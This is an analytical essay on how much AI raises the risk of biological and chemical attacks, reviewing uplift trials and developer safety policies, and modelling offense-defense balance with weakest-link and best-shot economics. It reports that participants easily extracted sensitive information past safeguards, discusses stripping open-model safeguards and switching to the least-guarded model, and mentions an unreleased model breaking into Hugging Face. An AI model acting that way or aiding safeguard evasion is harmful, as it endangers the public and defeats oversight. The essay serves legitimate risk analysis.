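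Aum's failure supports Amodei in one respect. The group could pay for equipment and staff, so it probably lacked know-how, which AI makes easier to get. But a group can also fail because its leaders choose badly, its members hide mistakes or it rushes to meet a deadline, and good technical advice might not prevent any of that. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, pointed out that researchers understand the operational side of such attacks less well than the laboratory side. Most AI tests cover only the laboratory side, so they could miss the kind of help that Aum needed in Tokyo.

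The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax expert at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. If so, he learned his skills and got his material through work meant to protect the public. Every new laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens for defense adds to the number of people who could misuse them.

The finding is open to doubt. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court ever tested the evidence. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) that nobody has ever proved the case with total confidence. Amodei writes only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated"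 the attacks.

If the FBI was right, the case also shows that screening and seniority are weaker protection than they appear. If 10,000 Americans had comparable access, one attacker among them would be a rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times Bostrom's guess. But a single case can't establish a rate, and someone who sends a few letters may not want to kill millions.

### What AI adds to a written plan

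Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do a task when they use AI rather than existing tools. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Most studies so far have asked people to answer questions or write plans, because that is cheaper and safer than laboratory work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on difficult biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and switched between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did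 longer programming tasks, each working either with AI or without it throughout.

Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. That comparison is rougher because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online, but those flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models, despite safeguards that differ between developers.

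AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. The novices didn't make full use of the models, so practice or better software could increase uplift even if the models didn't improve.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that tested attack planning, which is closer to the real concern than answering questions. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. People using Claude 4 models with their safeguards removed scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer errors serious enough to make them fail. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic ran the trials on its own models, though it had little commercial reason to exaggerate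 their danger.

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) described a trial with more highly trained people. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and all but two participants had at least four critical failures.

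The same trial shows why small differences between models' results deserve caution. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while an earlier group using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. This probably does not mean the newer model was worse at biology, because each group had only ten people and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

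### What AI adds in a laboratory

A written procedure helps only someone who can carry it out. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If a lack of this knowledge is the main obstacle to an attack, better written procedures will not produce many more successful attackers.

The largest published test of this began in June 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real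 laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus, using one that does not cause disease. Staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

AI made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Researchers could analyze the effect of heavier AI use on only one task, and heavier users did no better at it.

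The details were somewhat less reassuring. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and completed more of the intermediate steps at 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI slightly reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from the same period suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling. However, the two groups of researchers measured different tasks, so both estimates could be right.

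So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out much of what a real attacker must do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process, so it is a poor guide to how many novices could carry out an attack, with or without AI.

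The trial also offers a little evidence on patience. Although participants were paid by the hour, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A determined attacker would have stronger reasons to continue, but would lack the trial's pay, equipment and fixed schedule.

#### Bad advice or unskilled hands

A reanalysis by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), questions whether clumsy laboratory work was the main reason for failure. It looked at one task in which people first had to choose the right components, which they could do entirely at a computer. By the original count, 56 people with AI chose correctly but only 12 of them (about 21 percent) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look very difficult.

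The trial's notebooks showed that many people had requested several components, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded, twice the earlier figure. Many of the others had followed incorrect advice from the AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

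The 41 percent figure is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. And better advice on one step does not guarantee success at the next. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that AI can't help because what people lack is manual skill. A new trial with current models might well find more uplift.

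Jia and colleagues, who also work at SecureBio, argue that people overrate tacit knowledge because they treat very different skills as one. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without a teacher, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They believe the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills. A small pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 points the same way. Eight people with little experience attempted basic laboratory procedures, and all of them did surprisingly well, with or without AI. In the Active Site trial, 55 percent of people without AI grew human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. But the argument has limits, since about 94 percent of participants in the same trial did not finish the core tasks in eight weeks. A project can still be difficult when it requires several easy skills to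 work in sequence.

### Novices or people with some training

Moulange thinks much of the debate is mistaken to focus on complete beginners. He told Wiblin that researchers have looked for uplift in novices and found little, while evidence of uplift for people with PhD-level training has grown with each generation of models. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed also worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virology researcher.

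Wiblin suggested a way to picture this: an S-shaped curve, with a person's expertise on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical one. At the left end, people fail however much help they get. At the right end, they succeed without help. AI makes the largest difference in the steep middle part. One common formula for such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s - d))

where s is the person's skill, d is the difficulty of the task and e is about 2.718. In the table below, AI adds two points to everyone's skill. The numbers are illustrations, chosen to show the shape.

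| Skill compared with difficulty | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points below | 0.0006% | 0.0045% | 0.04 |
| 6 points below | 0.25% | 1.8% | 16 |
| 1 point below | 27% | 73% | 462 |
| 4 points above | 98.2% | 99.8% | 16 |

People just below the required level gain far more from AI than anyone else, as Moulange expects, but there are far more novices. If 8,000 willing novices were six points below the required level and all of them tried, AI would add about 124 successes. If they were 12 points below, it would add only 0.3. Among ten willing people with some training who were one point below, it would add about five. So which group adds more danger depends heavily on how far novices are from the required level, which researchers do not know. The difficulty of the weapon matters too. Wiblin pointed out that novices might be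 on the steep part of the curve for a simple chemical attack, while only a state program might be close enough to benefit on the hardest biological projects.

Experiments from 2026 partly support Moulange's view. In June, Anthropic found in chemical weapons tests that Claude Mythos 5 gave more useful help to people with more expertise. Chemists with PhDs but no weapons background also did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone, though there were only seven chemists with the model and three without it.

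The same report described an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. For this task, AI seems to have replaced specialist knowledge for people who already had a scientific education.

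Specialists did slightly better when the exercise was repeated in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, but specialists were better at noticing small technical problems that the model had missed. In separate tests of the model's help with weapons, users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. This may be why training still matters, because a beginner given nine correct instructions and one wrong one may not know which to doubt.

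No attack plan from Anthropic's trials with people has yet been good enough to work as written. In June, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, tried to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, seems to have changed this only modestly. In a set of research exercises described in its system card, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that this model crossed a dangerous line, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a model that did.

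Most of the evidence on trained people comes from one company and from groups of about a dozen people or fewer. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to arrange independent risk assessments. They also noted that the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. That judgment is precautionary and goes further than the evidence from the laboratory trial with novices.

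### How much comfort a quiet history offers

Maxwell Tabarrok would expect this worry to fade, as similar ones have. He notes that the price of reading a genome fell a millionfold with no visible rise in attacks. He also points out that war deaths per head of world population rose and fell sharply between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to bombers. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to provide strong evidence.

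War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defense. They depend on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up, and that number may stay constant even when tactics change completely. War deaths also vary enormously over time, and a flat long-run trend can include a catastrophe, as it would if deaths from disease rose a thousandfold and then returned to normal.

Cyber security has a similar problem. People put valuable things online because they can protect them reasonably well, so the share of online value that attackers steal can stay steady even when the balance between attack and defense moves. Technology can shift that balance a long way, as encryption did in favor of defenders. In the Second World War, teams of expert codebreakers worked to break military ciphers, and it was unclear whether they would succeed. Today anyone can download free software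 with far stronger encryption.

Tabarrok attributes the stability he sees to attackers' need to defend themselves too. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes each attacker more vulnerable. This is a sensible account of wars between states, but it does not apply to a lone person who has nothing to defend after the attack and may not plan to survive it.

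The falling price of sequencing is weaker evidence than it looks. Sequencing reads a genome but doesn't build a virus, so making it cheap removes only one of several barriers. Most of the price fall also happened while sequencing was still far too expensive for any individual. A drop from $100 million to $1 million makes no difference to someone who has $10,000. Individuals have been able to afford sequencing for only about a decade, so we can learn little from most of the millionfold fall about what they would do with it.

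The historical record is also subject to a selection effect, since nobody could study it if civilization had already collapsed. But smaller disasters would still appear in it, and an attack by a small group that killed a million people would be well documented. The absence of such attacks is evidence that few people have had both the means and the wish to carry one out. It is weaker evidence about pathogens that spread by themselves, because the first successful attack with one might also be the largest.

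Even without this selection effect, a short record leaves a lot of room. Suppose that the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack is p and never changes. The probability of 80 quiet years in a row is

(1 - p)^80

If the chance of such an attack is p each year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.7 percent. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer, 3/80, so 80 years without an attack are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to about 3.75 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years would be about 85 percent. Ten years without one, roughly the period of affordable sequencing, would be compatible with a risk of up to 26 percent a year.

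These are upper limits, and the true risk was probably much lower. But the record does not rule out a present risk that is small and growing. Moulange, for example, estimates a 1 to 2 percent chance that someone will cause a viral pandemic with the help of AI in 2026. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but for most of those 80 years nobody had an AI model to ask for help.

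Tabarrok is right that predictions of disaster from new technology have a poor record. That record should lower anyone's initial estimate of the risk, but it can't replace direct evidence of what AI lets people do. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

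### The falling price of capable AI

The number of people who can get expert help from AI also depends on its price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI help that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $46 after three. Almost anyone could soon afford an ability that only a well-funded group can afford at first.

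Ordinary chatbots are already cheap, so price matters most for the newest abilities, which may at first require many copies of an expensive model working for days. Price also matters for undoing safeguards. Moulange told Wiblin that the most promising protection for open-weight models is to train them without dangerous information. He said that putting the information back now costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and he expects that to fall to thousands within two years.

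A 13-fold fall in price does not mean that 13 times as many people can cause mass harm. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with the models than the models did alone. Laboratory space, materials and practice are also not getting cheaper nearly as fast. As expert advice becomes nearly free, society's protection will depend more on those physical obstacles and on how few people want to overcome them.

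## How separate defenses combine into overall protection

Thousands of organizations maintain the remaining obstacles to misuse. A hospital protects its own computers, a laboratory controls its own samples, and an AI company puts safeguards on its own models. Their total spending is one measure of aggregate defensive capability, but the same amount can provide very different levels of safety, depending on how the separate efforts combine.

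### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists call protection a public good when it benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that his colleagues had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of what each person contributes. He described two other rules, under which it is the smallest contribution or the largest. Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems and illustrated them with city walls. If x1 to xn are the efforts of n defenders, overall protection F follows one of these formulas:

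- Total effort: F = x1 + x2 + ... + xn. Many builders work on one wall, and its strength depends on all their work together.
- Weakest link: F = min(x1, x2, ..., xn). The wall varies in height, and attackers cross at the lowest point.
- Best shot: F = max(x1, x2, ..., xn). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Zuckerberg's argument that defenders will have more computing power assumes that overall protection is the sum of what each defender contributes. That is true of some tasks, such as searching one widely used program for flaws, where every extra computer helps. But when hospitals share a network, strong defenses at most of them don't make up for weak defenses at another if an intruder who gets into one can reach all the others.

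The rules also give people different reasons to free ride, meaning to rely on other people's effort instead of making their own. In Varian's model, defender i gains v if the system holds, pays c for each unit of effort, and chooses x to maximize

P(F)v - cx

where P(F) is the chance that the system holds. Each defender adds effort until one more unit would cost more than the protection it buys. As an illustration, suppose that P(F) = 1 - e^-F and that a unit of effort costs $1 million. Two companies share a system whose failure would cost the larger one $100 million and the smaller one $10 million.

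| Rule | Chance the system holds if each company suits itself | Chance if they minimize their joint costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Best shot | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Weakest link | 90.0% at best | 98.2% |

Under total effort and best shot, the larger company makes all the effort and the smaller one free rides. Under weakest link, neither can free ride, because one company's effort cannot replace the other's. But the smaller company stops at 90 percent, since more protection would cost it more than it would save, and the larger company stops there too because any extra effort would be wasted. Protection can also end up below 90 percent. If each company expects the other to do little, both do little, because neither gains by improving alone.

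Moving from 90 to 98.2 percent would benefit the larger company by about $6.5 million and cost the smaller one about $0.9 million. The larger company could therefore pay for the smaller one's improvements and still be much better off. Under the weakest-link rule, a well-protected organization often gains the most safety by spending on another organization's defenses.

Hirshleifer found that people's tendency to provide too little is milder under weakest link than under an ordinary sum, and worse under best shot. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in turn in a laboratory and confirmed the predictions for all three rules.

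In Varian's weakest-link model, identical defenders can reach the level of protection that is best for society without coordinating. If they differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Adding defenders then makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a very careless member. If one organization in 100 neglects its protection, a group of ten has about a 10 percent chance of including one that does, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one.

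### Holding every front

Varian also considers one attacker and one defender contesting a single system. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its stakes than the attacker's are, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. Society has far more to lose from a catastrophe than any attacker can spend, so this result favors the majority when there is only one system to defend.

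The advantage shrinks as the number of fronts grows. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models an attacker and a defender who decide at the same time how much to spend on each of n fronts. The defender's chance of holding a front is its share of the two sides' spending there, and the outcome on one front doesn't affect the others. The defender gains a prize worth D if every front holds; otherwise the attacker gains a prize worth A. Both sides lose whatever they spend.

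If D is at least (n - 1) times A, both sides spend something on every front. The defender outspends the attacker by a ratio of D to A, and the chance that every front holds is

(D / (A + D))^n

If D is smaller than that, the defender gains nothing on average. It defends all the fronts with probability D / ((n - 1)A), and otherwise surrenders and spends nothing. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) proved in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* that the model has no other equilibrium, meaning no other pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. In the table below, the defender's prize is worth ten times the attacker's.

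| Fronts | Chance that the defender fights | Chance that every front holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% |
| 5 | 100% | 62% |
| 11 | 100% | 35% |
| 101 | 10% | 4% |

With five fronts, a defender who spends ten times as much as the attacker still loses 38 percent of the time. Clark and Konrad found that when there are enough fronts, even an advantage on each one does not protect the defender.

A society facing mass death would hardly surrender, and the model can represent this by giving the defender a larger prize. If the defender's prize were worth 1,000 times the attacker's, the defender would contest every front and hold all 101 fronts at once about 90 percent of the time. Higher stakes therefore make the defender safer, but they have to grow along with the number of fronts. The model is less realistic about the attacker, who has no fixed budget and spends money on every front at once.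 A lone person with few resources would more likely concentrate on one.

The defender gains little when the attacker concentrates on one front. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe a version in which whoever spends more on a front always wins it. The attacker strikes at most one front, choosing the front and the amount of force at random, and the defender has to guard them all because it cannot predict the choice. With prizes in the same ratio of ten to one, the attacker wins 25 percent of the time with five fronts and 95 percent of the time with 101.

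Students in a laboratory experiment also tended to concentrate their attacks. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play both versions of the game with four targets. In the version where spending only shifted the odds, theory predicted that attackers would go after all four targets. They did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked one target at most. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that concentrating felt natural because one success was enough to win. The instructions called the targets "boxes", so the students were not imitating terrorists. If real attackers behave the same way, defenders will see few attacks on most targets and may wrongly conclude that those targets need little protection.

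### Equal averages with unequal risk

Suppose a thousand sites each stop 99.9 percent of attacks, so an attack on any of them has a 0.1 percent chance of success. Now suppose 999 of the sites stop every attack and one stops none. The average is the same, and an attacker who picks a site at random still succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, but an attacker who can find the open site always succeeds.

Attackers who choose a site at random succeed at the average of the sites' failure rates, while attackers who know which site is weakest succeed at the highest of those rates. Real attackers include both kinds. If only one in ten can find the open site and the others guess, about 10 percent of attempts succeed, a hundred times the average failure rate.

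Uneven protection is worse than even protection when an attacker can keep trying sites until he finds the gap. If he tries 100 different sites without being caught, he has about a 10 percent chance of success whether the sites are equally strong or one is open. If he tries all 1,000, his chance rises to 63 percent if the sites are equally strong and 100 percent if one is open. Uneven protection is therefore tolerable only while looking for gaps is slow, expensive or likely to lead to arrest.

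Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness also usually takes less coordination than comprehensive defense. In the example, one person can find the open site, but defenders need all thousand organizations to install repairs, including any that are slow to do so. A single site can have several barriers, which combine differently because an attacker must get past all of them.

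### When better protection moves the attack elsewhere

Improving defenses at some sites may send attackers to the others, an effect called displacement. If 100 attackers spread themselves evenly across ten sites, and each attack has a 10 percent chance of success, about ten attacks succeed. Suppose nine of the sites then reduce that chance to 1 percent. About two attacks would succeed if the attackers stayed where they were, but about ten would succeed if they all moved to the tenth site.

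Attacks on the nine improved sites would stop, and their operators would rightly conclude that the investment had protected them. But a government that judged the program by those nine sites would credit it with preventing nine successful attacks when it had prevented none. Reducing the tenth site's failure rate to 2 percent would do more for society than all the earlier work, though only because the earlier work left attackers with no easier target.

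Displacement is rarely complete. Some attackers have a grudge against one organization and won't attack another. Others can't reach the weaker site or don't know it is weaker, so defenders lose less to displacement when they keep their improvements secret. Targets also differ in how much damage an attack would do. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible would choose the site where the chance of success multiplied by the damage is highest. If an attack on the open site would do only a twentieth of the damage, its 10 percent chance of success would be worth half as much to him as a 1 percent chance at one of the others. Defenders should therefore put the most protection where a successful attack would do the most damage, and try to lower the highest expected damage at any site.

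Attacks meant to cause mass harm may be more prone to displacement than ordinary crime in one respect. A bank robber needs a place with money, and a vengeful employee wants to hurt a particular company, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care where the attack begins. Such people are so rare that nobody has measured how readily they switch targets.

### The least guarded AI model that is capable enough

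People who want harmful help from AI can switch between models more easily than between physical targets. Suppose one model blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, a second blocks 95 percent, and an older third model blocks none but can help only with easier tasks. An attacker can use the third model for the easier tasks and face no barrier, even though the three models block about 65 percent of dangerous requests on average. For the harder tasks, his best option is the second model, so raising the first model's block rate from 99 to 99.9 percent would make no difference to him. Once an unguarded model can do the harder tasks too, he faces no barrier there either.

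In general, the protection from AI safeguards is only as strong as the safeguards on the least protected model capable of the task. Average protection still matters for attackers who don't look for that model, which probably includes many impulsive people who would use whatever chatbot they already had.

Developers recognize the problem in their own safety rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the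 rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that an upcoming system might have reached a critical level of cyber ability, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

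Anthropic has gone further in tying its commitments to what others do. It originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that approach in February 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

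How much this relaxes depends on the danger. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still plans to maintain or strengthen its present safeguards whatever its rivals do. The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is larger for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It recommends that every developer secure such models against even well-funded groups, but its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as today's to more uses and to advise policymakers on early detection. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first. This fairly describes the lost promise to pause, but not the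 safeguards against known weapons.

Both companies are right that if an equally capable model with no safeguards is already available, one more adds little to the danger from people who know about the first. But this holds only if the models are equally capable. A slightly more capable model may bring a new task within an attacker's reach, in which case its safeguards were the weakest link for that task and relaxing them does real damage. OpenAI's promise to check the overall risk covers this, although the company would be doing the check itself.

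Matching the weakest rival can also keep everyone's effort low, as in Varian's model, because nobody gains by improving alone. Anthropic tries to address this with extra commitments that apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A legal minimum would be more direct. Varian shows that when protection depends on the weakest defender, simply making whoever is involved pay for the damage doesn't generally produce enough effort. Courts need to set a standard of care and make those who fall below it pay. Anthropic similarly favors having outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, using similar standards across countries.

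Open-weight models make a high minimum level of protection harder to achieve, because their developers cannot supervise people who run the models on their own computers. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) judges safeguards to be modestly effective on models that companies host themselves, with attackers and defenders both continuing to improve. But he writes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which he describes as unconstrained and already powerful enough for many harmful purposes. He concludes that preventing misuse by these users is impractical and that policymakers should focus on limiting the consequences. This is an expert's assessment rather than an experiment, and it doesn't show how many attackers would switch to open models.

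Rescorla also estimates that the best Chinese models, which are the strongest open-weight models, have historically lagged the leading closed models by around six months to a year. He notes that two recent ones, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, competed with the leading models on some tasks. If the lag persists, strong safeguards on closed models keep a new dangerous ability from most attackers for several months, and after that protection depends on the open models. Training models without dangerous information, which Moulange considers the most promising protection for open weights, would work only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model did it.

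The most destructive attacks may still require a very capable model, because even models ahead of the open ones have not yet helped anyone in Anthropic's trials write a workable plan. While that remains true, the least guarded models are probably too weak to be useful for those attacks, and the safeguards that matter are those on the strongest models.

### When one success protects everyone

Some defenses follow the best-shot rule, which makes the majority's numbers a great advantage. Hirshleifer associated the rule with a single prize of overwhelming importance that any one person's effort might secure. Examples are a vaccine against a new disease and a repair to a program that millions of people use. It doesn't matter if most attempts to produce one fail, as long as one succeeds.

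The formula for the chance that at least one attacker succeeds also applies to defenders looking for a repair. If 20 research teams each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 - 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Defenders can also combine their best researchers, computers and data in one place, which is hard for attackers who must hide from the police.

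Shared defenses also have a cost advantage. Kovenock and Roberson describe investments that strengthen every front at once for the same price as strengthening a few. In the earlier example, separate protection cost $6 million per site. If a shared repair that did the same job cost $1 billion to develop and almost nothing to copy, it would be cheaper than separate protection for more than about 166 sites.

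The main weakness of best-shot defenses is free riding, since each company may hope that another will pay for the research. These defenses therefore often need public money or a large organization with a strong reason to act alone. In the illustration with two companies, the larger one had enough at stake to bring protection within a tenth of a percentage point of the best joint result. If there were thousands of small beneficiaries and no large one, the research might never start.

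Incomplete delivery can also make protection depend on the weakest link again. If 98 percent of 10,000 sites install a repair, 200 remain open, and an attacker who can find one of them gains no less than before. Gaps in vaccination do less harm, because each person who takes a vaccine may also help to protect others. Repairs and vaccines are usually specific to a threat, so an attacker who knows what defenders have prepared for can look for something else. Vaccines against 20 diseases do not protect anyone from a twenty-first, unless what researchers learned from the first 20 helps them make the next one in time.

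## What happens when attackers and defenders both grow stronger

When defenders improve, attackers usually do too, because they can use many of the same AI models and cheaper computing helps both sides. In mathematical models of attack and defense, equal growth can make attacks either easier or harder, even though the ratio between the two sides' abilities stays the same when both double. The result depends mostly on whether defenders can ever run out of gaps to close.

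### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in the same proportion. In one of their examples, a country can afford to wall only half its border, so an invader goes through the other half. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader's larger army has no gap to use. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had doubled their resources.

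They apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker makes A units of effort to find them and the defender makes D units, and each unit finds one flaw on average until none are left. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

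Expected unpatched finds = min(N, A) × (N - min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the fraction of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table below shows what happens in a system with ten flaws when both sides make equal effort. The last column is a further calculation that assumes each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws at random.

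| Flaws each side finds | Expected unpatched finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first, growth on both sides favors the attacker, because two searchers who have each found only a few flaws have probably found different ones. The attacker's advantage peaks at 2.5 unpatched flaws, when each side finds five. After that, the attacker has fewer unpatched flaws to use, and has none once the defender finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this last stage defensive saturation. Once the defender reaches it, even an attacker with a hundred times the defender's budget gains nothing.

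The expected number of unpatched flaws falls by almost two-thirds between the peak and the point where each side finds nine, but the last column shows that the attacker still has a 90 percent chance of holding at least one. Until the defender found the tenth flaw, the decline would do little to stop someone who needs only one to cause a catastrophe, though it would reduce the gains of a thief who profits from every flaw.

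Defenders who search harder than attackers do better, but how much better depends on which weaknesses each side finds. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Andrew Lohn, 2025) compares a defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses with an attacking AI that finds a thousand. The attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If both search at random and there are 1,001,000 weaknesses in all, the defender fixes 99.9 percent of them, but the attacker still has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that remains.

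Lohn also describes the opposite case, in which the superior AI finds every flaw the inferior one finds and more, so an attacker with the inferior AI gets nothing. Zuckerberg's argument that defenders can get more intelligence out of the same models is much stronger if AI works this way. Real tools probably fall between the two cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when the two sides' discoveries overlap more, and they suggested that the discoveries of highly optimized tools might overlap more than those of human experts. They therefore considered the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous.

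Their model also helps explain an older disagreement. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that searching for flaws did defenders little good, because attackers were unlikely to find the same ones. That is correct when defenders find only a small share of the flaws. If a system has 10,000 flaws, fixing ten reduces the number an attacker can expect to find by only 0.1 percent, while fixing 9,900 reduces it by 99 percent. Rescorla's argument is therefore good evidence about small searches, but not about a search that AI has made thousands of times larger.

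### The conditions for defensive saturation

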